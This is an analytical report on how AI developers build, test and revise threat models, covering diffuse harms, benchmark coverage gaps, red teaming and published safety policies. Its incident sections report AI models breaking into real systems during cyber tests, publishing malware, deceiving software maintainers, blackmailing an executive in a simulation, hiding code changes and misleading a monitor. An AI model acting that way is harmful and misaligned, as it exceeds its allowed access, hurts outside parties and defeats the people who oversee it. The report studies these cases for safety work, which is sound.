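- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
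- Severe: the harm would be on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Immediate or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of influence operations. A similar criterion in Meta's framework excludes gradual harms.

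By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in identified high-stakes contexts, where this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. The threshold includes effects over a series of interactions, which a test of a single message would miss. But it only concerns misuse in particular settings, so it would not cover the budgeting advice or the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

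The experiments give each company some support. Persuasion is clearly measurable, as Google DeepMind's approach requires. It is much more doubtful that a persuasion score "closely tracks" severe harm, given how little the covert chatbot achieved in eight weeks. Gradual disempowerment could meet OpenAI's last criterion, because Kulveit and colleagues describe it as effectively irreversible, but no existing test of a model closely tracks it.

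### Five alternatives to a pathway test

| Method | What it measures | When it gives an answer | Can the result be traced to one model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal loop model | How effects might reinforce one another | Before the harm | No |
| Dose and exposure estimate | Likely total effect, given reach and frequency | Before release or soon after | Yes, with the developer's usage figures |
| Long-running trial | Changes in people who use a model for weeks or months | After months | Yes |
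| Usage data | What people use a model for, and how often | Days or weeks after release | Yes, but it does not measure harm |
| Population indicators | Changes across a whole society | After years | Rarely |

A causal loop model is a diagram of quantities that raise or lower one another, with equations where researchers can estimate them. Suppose AI does 10% of paid work and this share grows by a tenth each year, reaching 26% after ten years. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which companies use their profits from AI to weaken the rules that limit it. If this loop adds half a percentage point to the annual growth rate for each percentage point of AI's share, the share reaches 73% after ten years. If the loop is half as strong, the share reaches 40%.

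After three years, the three versions stand at 13%, 16% and 14%, differences that official statistics might not detect. The model therefore cannot predict which future will happen, though it can help researchers identify the quantity they most need to measure. It also depends on the assumptions built into it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. Failing economies and states might also slow AI research, and a good model would include that feedback.

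A dose and exposure estimate multiplies the number of people reached by how often they are exposed and how much each exposure changes them. It is hard to know how repeated exposures combine. If the 12.9-point effect measured by Hackenburg and colleagues faded at a constant rate to 1.9 points over ten months, each month would retain about 83% of the previous month's effect. Someone who had one such conversation every month would eventually move by about 74 points if the effects added up. That is implausible on a 100-point scale, since many people start too close to one end to move so far. Nobody knows whether the true figure is nearer 13 or 50, and Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on repeated conversations.

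Long-running trials could answer that question, and random assignment makes them the best way to trace an effect to a particular model, but they need to be large. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in answers to a yes-or-no question, though asking the same people before and after would reduce this number. Trials also miss effects that spread to everyone. If AI advice causes a recession, people in the comparison group lose jobs too, so the difference between the groups may be close to zero. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals would capture some of these effects but cost much more.

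A developer can use usage data to measure exposure, by counting how many people ask its model about voting or debt and how often they return. Kulveit and colleagues also want developers to monitor how their deployed systems influence users. However, normally only the developer has these records, and they don't show what would have happened if those people had asked a friend or a search engine instead.

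For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. Some of these could rise for harmless reasons. Laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company that delegates decisions to AI may be serving its customers better. Ordinary measures of prosperity could miss the problem, because GDP might grow quickly while people lost influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has yet worked out how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, or where the tipping points are.

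### Do diffuse harms belong in model assessments?

A company assessing a model usually has to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. Critics of including diffuse harms can argue that no result would help with this decision. If one company withheld its model, people would get similar budgeting advice from another, and the company could not say what score would be too high. Labour ministries, election regulators and competition authorities have powers that a testing team lacks. Vague categories might also take time from biological and cyber tests, where a result can lead directly to a safeguard.

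However, the choice of what to test influences what companies spend money on and what the public considers an AI risk. *What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that structural risks could be catastrophic even if developers design AI safely and people use it responsibly. A policy that covers only fast, measurable harms will favour those harms however large the others are. A company could then pass every test in its framework while contributing to a harm that the framework excludes by definition, and better testing would not fix this.

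The critics are right about the total harm, but developers can test for some of the factors that contribute to it. Before release, they can check how persuasive a model is, whether it volunteers political opinions, and whether it would follow an operator's instruction to steer users secretly, and then change the model in response. A public body should assess the total across all models. It would need usage figures from every large developer in a common format, but companies can currently choose whether to share them.

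## What do threat models miss, and can open-ended exploration find it?

A company that leaves gradual harms out of its assessment usually does so on purpose, but other harms go untested because nobody noticed they were missing. A coverage gap is a way of causing harm that no test in the assessment would reveal. Gaps can arise at any stage between imagining a harm and running a test.

### Five kinds of coverage gap

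A threat model can miss a harm because nobody imagined it. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Few people listing the harms an AI system could cause would have thought of an invented witness statement.

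In other cases, designers know about the harm but leave out a route to it, such as the victim's own AI tool in the Binance theft.

Designers can also list a step and never test it. In the invoice fraud, the study with the accounts clerks tested whether a model could win trust, but nobody tested whether it could help move the stolen money.

A test can also assume the wrong actor or the wrong tools. A trial with a plain chatbot reveals little about what fraudsters can do with bought software that stores earlier emails and schedules replies.

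Finally, testers usually assess one model at a time, while an attacker can combine several. Suppose one model succeeds 90% of the time at researching a firm but only 10% of the time at winning trust, and a second model has the reverse success rates. Either model alone completes both steps 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). A fraudster who uses each model for its stronger step succeeds 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The same can happen when people with different skills work together.

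An assessor can find an untested step by comparing the tests with the threat model, and a wrong tool setting by comparing the tests with the actor profile. Finding a route that the threat model doesn't list takes knowledge of how attackers work. If the threat model omits a harm altogether, checking the tests against it won't reveal the omission.

### What a claim of complete coverage assumes

A developer who argues that a model is safe because it failed every dangerous capability test is assuming, among other things, that the tests had no important gaps. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed three assumptions that such an argument makes about existing models and seven about future ones, and considered whether a developer could justify each.

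| Assumption | Could a developer justify it? |
|---|---|
| *Existing models* | |
| Testers have considered every relevant threat | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for AI acting on its own |
| A model that fails the proxy task would fail the dangerous task | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for AI acting on its own |
| Testers have brought out the model's full ability | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for AI acting on its own |
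| *Future models* | |
| Testers have considered every threat from the next models | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for AI acting on its own |
| The tasks measure the precursor capabilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| Models need the precursors before they become dangerous | Not rigorously at present |
| Testers have brought out the full precursor abilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
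| The gap between precursor and danger is long enough | No |
| Testers are tracking everything that raises capabilities | Possibly, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts from the tests are accurate | No track record yet |

Misuse is easier to anticipate because testers only have to think of the routes malicious people could find. Specialists in crime or weapons can help, though it would be hard to think of everything a well-resourced state might. When the AI system is the actor, testers have to think of every route the system could find, including ones that would not occur to a person. The system might also succeed without the skill that a proxy task measures.

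Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions so that outside experts can review them. Development would stop if tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. They thought developers should still run tests that rest on unjustified assumptions, because the results are informative, but should not use those tests as proof of safety.

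Applied strictly, this rule would already stop a lot of work. Barnett and Thiergart wanted the assumptions about high-risk systems to hold "with very high probability", and they thought several could not currently be justified. People who think advanced AI should not proceed without such proof will think that result is right. A regulator who disagrees could still adopt only the disclosure requirement, because a published list of assumptions lets outsiders see which one an argument depends on most.

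But a list can become a formality. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a similar proposal, called a Validity Case, and warns that completing a documentation checklist does not connect the evidence to the claim. The proposal would also have the developer limit how far anyone relies on a result and give others an effective way to challenge it.

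A less absolute approach is to add Kaplan and Garrick's category for unlisted scenarios and estimate its probability partly from how often earlier assessments missed something.

### Counting 194,955 benchmark questions

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gap between the tests that companies publicly report and the risks that European regulators worry about. They started from the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the Act. The code specifies four systemic risks, which *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It also names 13 capabilities and nine propensities relevant to these risks.

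Prandi and colleagues read the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They picked five common ones and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. Together the six contained 194,955 questions. Researchers labelled 597 of these by hand with every capability and propensity that each one tested. They tried three AI models as judges and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the human labels, to label all the questions. Its agreement score was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

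| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| AI research and development | 0 |
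| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

Some of the counts differ by a few per cent elsewhere in the paper, but the counts of zero are probably right. The judge missed about 24% of the capability labels that people assigned, but if the benchmarks had contained three questions on self-replication and the judge's misses were independent, it would have missed all three only about 1.4% of the time (0.24³).

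It is less clear what the zeros imply about AI testing in general, because Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks and companies' confidential tests. Their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, but none of those are among the six. AISI had also already published RepliBench, which is devoted to self-replication. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that other tests exist, but argue that confidential ones are not part of any standard system of public accountability.

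The number of questions is also a poor measure of coverage. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, because the judge counted a wrong factual answer as a hallucination. The paper reports 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation based on questions about hallucination and bias, but only 642 questions concern manipulation itself. Conversely, one simulated attack on a company's network may reveal more about cyber capabilities than thousands of exam questions.

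The study is therefore good evidence that a developer cannot show compliance with the code by reporting general benchmark scores, though this is a fairly narrow conclusion. The zeros for collusion and conflict between AI systems may indicate a wider gap, since Anthropic was still adapting its own behavioural tests to multi-agent settings in September 2026.

### When the tests themselves caused harm

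The incidents of 2026 check threat models more directly, because they involved real harm that developers' tests had not predicted. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. It had disclosed three of them in July.

In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used a credential from one of them to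 enter a security company's database.

Other testers had similar problems. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise, as was its normal practice then, and the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations (summarised in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 such actions in AISI's tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They included creating false identities and deceiving software maintainers. OpenAI also reported that its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

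In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and worked around access restrictions. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

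Developers and researchers had considered part of this danger. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that a model able to escape containment could cause harm before its release. Anthropic had been using its models to look for weaknesses in its test environments since it developed Mythos Preview. The OpenAI models that escaped a sealed environment and entered Hugging Face's systems fit Barnett and Thiergart's threat model well.

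Anthropic's four incidents fit it poorly because the models had nothing to escape from, had no aim beyond finishing the exercise, and did not try to hide what they did. A risk report by Anthropic (2025) covered autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, which would exclude a break-in that led to nothing worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's earlier work on containment and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

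The threat models thus included the actor and the harm, but not this route. The tests also had a gap, because Anthropic had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its limits and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Anthropic also took time to understand what kind of failure had occurred. In July, it attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Its researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier claims about what the model had believed and concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Sealing the test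 environment would have prevented the break-ins without correcting this behaviour.

### Four ways to explore

Assessors can also look for gaps through open-ended exploration, examining what a model can or will do without first specifying a harm pathway.

Expert red teaming relies on people's curiosity and knowledge. While testing one Claude model before release, Anthropic gave it control of an email account at a fictional company, and in some runs the model used what it read to blackmail an executive. The situation was artificial, so the result may exaggerate what the model would do in a real office. People also tend to explore what they know, so a team of hackers might examine a model for weeks without asking it about biological viruses.

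In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had an AI model, which they called the scientist, do the exploring. The scientist looks at a sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new one and writes code to score it. It discards proposals too similar to earlier ones, then tries the rest on the model under test. When GPT-4o explored itself for 5,000 rounds, it produced 1,330 new tasks, at about ten cents each, in 25 groups. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

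Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, but these were slightly too high, so some of the recorded abilities were not real. The scores matched human judgments least well on very difficult tasks, which are most likely to matter for dangerous capabilities. The method was also limited to single text exchanges, so it could not have found an ability such as carrying out a ten-hour attack on a network.

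An automated behavioural audit explores how a model tends to behave. In Anthropic's Petri, for example, one AI model plays the users and simulates the tools, the model under test responds, and another model grades the result. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes simulated deployments in which agents altered records, hid a change to code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human who was acting for them.

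These audits can raise false alarms when the simulation is unconvincing. A model that correctly concludes that the people in it aren't real may be less dangerous than its actions suggest, although Anthropic considers it worrying that a model would treat a simulation as permission to misbehave. The auditor also tries to elicit bad behaviour, which raises the measured rates. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misalignment as serious as Mythos 5 showed in the incidents.

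Studying real usage avoids the problem of realism because the events have already happened. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. That search had overlooked a set of runs with internet access, and a fourth incident came to light in August while staff were collecting records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records. A first filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious, so nearly all the flagged records were false alarms with respect to serious incidents.

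A monitor can also be misled by the model it is watching. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Usage records also have a more basic limit, because they reveal a harm only after someone could have suffered it.

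### What does it mean to find nothing?

A model entered real systems in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone sampling 1,000 runs under similar conditions would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one break-in. But when Anthropic's auditing tool simulated an exercise that couldn't be solved within its limits, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. At that rate, two runs would show the behaviour at least once 97% of the time. Even if the auditor's pressure inflated the rate, choosing the right conditions mattered far more than adding runs.

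| | Tests derived from a threat model | Open-ended exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Thorough on listed pathways, none on others | Wide but patchy, and may miss long or difficult pathways |
| Repeatability | High, because every model gets the same tasks | Lower, because results depend on who or what explores |
| Cost | High to design, lower to repeat | From cents per automated task to weeks of experts' time, plus the work of checking each finding |
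| Meaning of a null result | The model probably cannot do the task, if elicitation was good | These explorers found nothing under the conditions they tried |

Explorers can make a null result more informative by tracking how often they still find something new. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the tasks that GPT-4o proposed were still new, so the search had not exhausted its abilities. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, the model that proposes tasks, it found 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, many of them more abstract or creative. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models and adding the method to existing safety tests instead of replacing them.

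Two separate teams can also estimate how many problems they have both missed, using a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one red team finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with ten in common. The second team found half of the problems the first team found, so it probably finds about half of all problems, which suggests a total of 30 (20 × 15 / 10). Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five. If they had found only three problems in common, the estimated total would be 100, with 68 still unknown.

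The estimate is too low if both teams look in the same places. Two teams of hackers would find many of the same problems and might both miss the false police tip. An assessor therefore learns more from teams with different backgrounds, even though their findings will overlap less.

### Borrowing from chemical plants and aircraft

Engineers have methods that give the search more structure than free exploration without requiring a list of attacks. The British chemical company ICI developed one of them, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in the 1960s. A team describes how each part of a plant should work, then uses guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late" to imagine how that part could deviate. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow.

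Applied to a cybersecurity exercise for an AI model, the guide words produce questions like these:

| Intention | Guide word | Departure | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can find the hidden text | No | The exercise has no solution | The model searches elsewhere |
| The model can reach only the simulated network | More | It can also reach the internet | It attacks real systems |
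| The name refers to a fictional company | As well as | A real company has the same name | It attacks that company |
| Someone stops a run that goes wrong | Late | Staff read the record afterwards | The attack continues for hours |

All four departures occurred in the incidents of 2026, but the right rows are easy to choose in hindsight. A team with 12 features and seven guide words would have 84 combinations to consider, most of them harmless or meaningless. The team would also have had to think of studying the test environment, which is where Anthropic's earlier work fell short.

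In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysts study who controls what. They first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the people and devices that control the process, with the instructions and feedback that pass between them. For each instruction, they ask whether harm could follow from failing to give it, giving it in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for reasons these errors might happen.

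In the AI exercises, one relevant instruction is "end the run". Harm follows if the model reaches a real system and nobody gives that instruction, perhaps because the staff believe the network is sealed. STPA is well suited to accidents like this, in which no machine breaks down and no attacker is involved, but the people in charge have different understandings of the system. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner is an example.

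Both methods need a description of the system. Testers can describe a test environment, and a firm can describe how its AI agent pays invoices, but nobody can describe every use of a general-purpose model. The methods also don't show how likely a departure is or what the model would do next. Testers still have to put the model in the situation and observe it to find that out.

### Turning a finding into a threat model

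An unexpected result becomes useful for later assessments once testers know what produced it. They can try to reproduce it, then change one condition at a time to see which ones matter. They can then write those conditions down as a threat model that specifies the actor, their access, the steps and the harm, and turn it into a fixed test for other models.

Anthropic followed up the blackmail finding by running similar experiments on models from several companies. Its later case studies of altered records and hidden code changes have the same purpose. The company describes them as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models" that testers can use to measure similar failures and build safeguards.

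The September assessment likewise led to tests based on the break-ins, which Anthropic now runs before release. In the simulated exercise with no permitted solution, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but still took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. Anthropic is also adding runs that last thousands of turns and other kinds of impossible tasks, and says that other gaps probably remain.

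A test can be too close to the incident that inspired it. Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its released models, including Mythos 5, carried it out. A developer who ran only that test would have found nothing wrong with Mythos 5, which took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs of the other exercise. The results may differ because Anthropic told the models in the Hugging Face simulation that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count.

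Testers can guard against this by varying whether the exercise has a solution, whether the internet is open, whether the prompt describes the connection correctly, and whether it states which targets are allowed. These four choices give 16 versions, and running each ten times would take 160 runs, about as many as Anthropic used for Mythos 5 in one scenario. The results would also show which conditions affect which models. When Anthropic's researchers added signs that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, while stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5.

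## How are threat models revised, documented and checked?

After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. A threat model can also go out of date without an incident, so its designers should decide in advance which events will make them revise it.

### When to revise a threat model

| Trigger | What changes in the threat model | Results that stop being informative |
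|---|---|---|
| A new model ability | The steps at which AI could help, and its role | Earlier failures at those steps |
| Cheaper tools | The actor's resources and number of attempts | Tests run with the old budget |
| An open-weight release | The baseline, and the actor's access to models without safeguards | Uplift over the old baseline; refusal rates for the public version |
| An incident | The route, and sometimes the actor or the harm | Clean results from tests that could not have revealed it |
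| A changed defence | The success rates of the steps it affects | Whole-attack tests against the old defence |
| A saturated test | Possibly nothing | Further high scores on that test |

In the invoice fraud, the designers assumed that the two fraudsters could not retrain a model. Suppose a company starts offering to retrain open-weight models for £500. The fraudsters have £2,000, so that assumption no longer holds, and the designers need to repeat the study with the accounts clerks using a retrained model. They can keep their estimate that banks freeze half of the transfers, because retraining does not affect it.

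When a test saturates, the threat model may still be correct, but its designers lose their evidence about one step. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated. Anthropic kept its rating of that risk at "low", but with less confidence. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch dangerous requests, and changed its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The models' test scores were still valid, but a defence had been weaker than the assessment assumed.

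Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Both triggers concern Anthropic's own models, so the policy lets the company wait for the next report if a rival releases a capable open-weight model or a defence fails.

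### From replication to AI research

Anthropic has revised its thresholds for autonomous AI more often than most other parts of its policy, and it explains each revision in a published change log.

| Version | Treatment of autonomy |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Autonomous replication triggers stronger safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replication becomes a checkpoint that prompts more testing; a threshold for advancing AI research is added |
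| 2.1, March 2025 | The research threshold is split in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A rewritten threshold covers AI that compresses two years of progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing |

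Anthropic said it originally chose replication to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024, it believed that replication at the level it had first considered did not require the stronger safeguards. It added AI research because rapid progress could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks, and because automated AI research might give early warning of automation in other fields.

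In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for entry-level research, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold.

Under the current policy, an AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress is one of two ways to meet the threshold. The other is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. In Anthropic's example of a doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would bring two years' worth of progress, or an 81-fold gain.

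In the July revision, Anthropic settled a harder case, in which AI doubles progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the pace is the same as before. For example, capabilities might have risen by ten points a year in the past and still do with AI's help, but would now rise by only five without it because the easy gains have run out. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might just continue. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this has been difficult to define.

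That reasoning fits a threat model in which the danger comes from speed. But a company in this position would depend on AI for half its progress, and its staff might understand less and less of how their models are built. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic warned in a securities filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes".

Zinner also compared three versions of that filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. This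 is compatible with the 10 November announcement, which was about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic also did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

### New evidence or a costly commitment?

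A company may revise a threat model because it has learned something or because an old commitment has become hard to keep. Anthropic has been open about one revision of the second kind. Its earlier policy committed it to adequate safeguards regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

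That is an argument about competition, not evidence that models are less dangerous. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, judged in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

The October 2024 revision is harder to classify. Anthropic had completed one round of tests three days late, and the new version extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic also had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the old policy, and the new version dropped that figure. It disclosed both lapses and explained that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. These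 explanations are plausible, but both changes also made the policy easier to comply with.

In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant for models that could help with weapons, to withstand sophisticated insiders. It justified the change with its threat model. Anthropic thought the main danger was that many people would get access to a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that bypasses the safeguards than through theft. Outsiders can at least examine this argument. One objection is that an insider who stole the weights could publish them, which would also give many people an unguarded model. The timing doesn't show whether Anthropic was responding to a closer look at the threat or to the cost of security, because it introduced the standard for Claude Opus 4 in the same month, which may have prompted either.

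To tell the two kinds of revision apart, an outsider would need a dated record of:

- the evidence that had appeared since the previous version
- how the company's latest models would be rated under the old wording and the new
- what it would have cost to keep the old commitment, including any delay to a release
- who objected, and why
- what evidence would lead the company to reverse the change

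The second item is the most useful. If the latest model would have crossed the old threshold but does not cross the new one, the company needs to explain the change much more carefully. The same comparison would help readers judge OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion. GAO wanted something similar from nuclear officials, who had changed their assumed attacker without explicit criteria.

Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of its policy with reasons for the changes, but its change log doesn't compare models' ratings under successive wordings. The company keeps a better record of its safety goals. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original text of a goal to make Anthropic's own search for ways around its safeguards at least as good as the combined efforts of outside participants in its reward programme. It shows that Anthropic set the goal in February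 with "moderate confidence", aimed to meet it by January 2027, and completed it in October 2026.

### What should the record contain?

A reviewer also needs a record of the threat model itself. For the invoice fraud, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Two people with no technical training, three months and £2,000 try to redirect a supplier's payment in five steps |
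| Sources | Bank records for the share of transfers frozen; the designers' own guess for the chance of gathering enough information |
| Assumptions | The fraudsters cannot retrain a model |
| Tests for each step | Winning trust: the study with the accounts clerks |
| Untested steps | Moving the money |
| Result that would change the conclusion | A larger trial that rules out a doubling of successful frauds |
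| Dissent | One designer thinks volunteers are more obliging than real employees |

A reader who learns that retraining has become cheap can use this record to find which assumption no longer holds and which test needs repeating. The entry on sources shows which figures come from data and which are guesses. The entry on dissent should include the reason for it, because a reviewer told only that "one of six designers disagreed" has nothing to check.

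STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, covers part of such a record. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's best performance, what baseline they used and how they interpreted the results. Readers can use these details to judge whether the test is sound. But because the standard is organised around tests, a developer could report every test perfectly without revealing that nobody had tested a particular step in the threat model, such as how the money would be moved.

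A safety case is organised around an argument, so a step without a test should appear as an unsupported claim. A reviewer who disproves one claim can also see which conclusions depend on it.

The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August Risk Report makes eight numbered claims, among them that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. The report describes eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and Claim 7 is that this threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic's support for Claim 7 is largely that it thought carefully about which pathways were possible. But because the claim is explicit, a critic who finds a ninth pathway knows which claim it undermines. The section also lists limitations and includes a review by Claude, which cannot count as an independent check because the argument is about Claude models.

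Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to describe the company's threat models, explain how it chose them, and present the test results, safeguards and remaining risk for each. The reports must also cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. The policy's list of contents does not require Anthropic to name the steps it did not test or to record dissent, although its leaders receive internal criticism of each draft.

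The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, applies to companies that choose to sign it. Signatories develop scenarios of how each systemic risk they identify could occur, and carry out risk modelling. They also test their AI models, partly with open-ended tests. They report the results to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary, so the AI Office can check the link between scenarios and tests more closely than outside researchers can.

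### An outside review of a survey

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows what an outsider can find with access to the underlying evidence. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. Most of its autonomy tests had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

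METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several problems with the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 1%. Employees could read in the survey's title and introduction that it would help to rule the threshold in or out, and one table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge accurately how much AI helps them, because such judgements had proved unreliable in its own trials.

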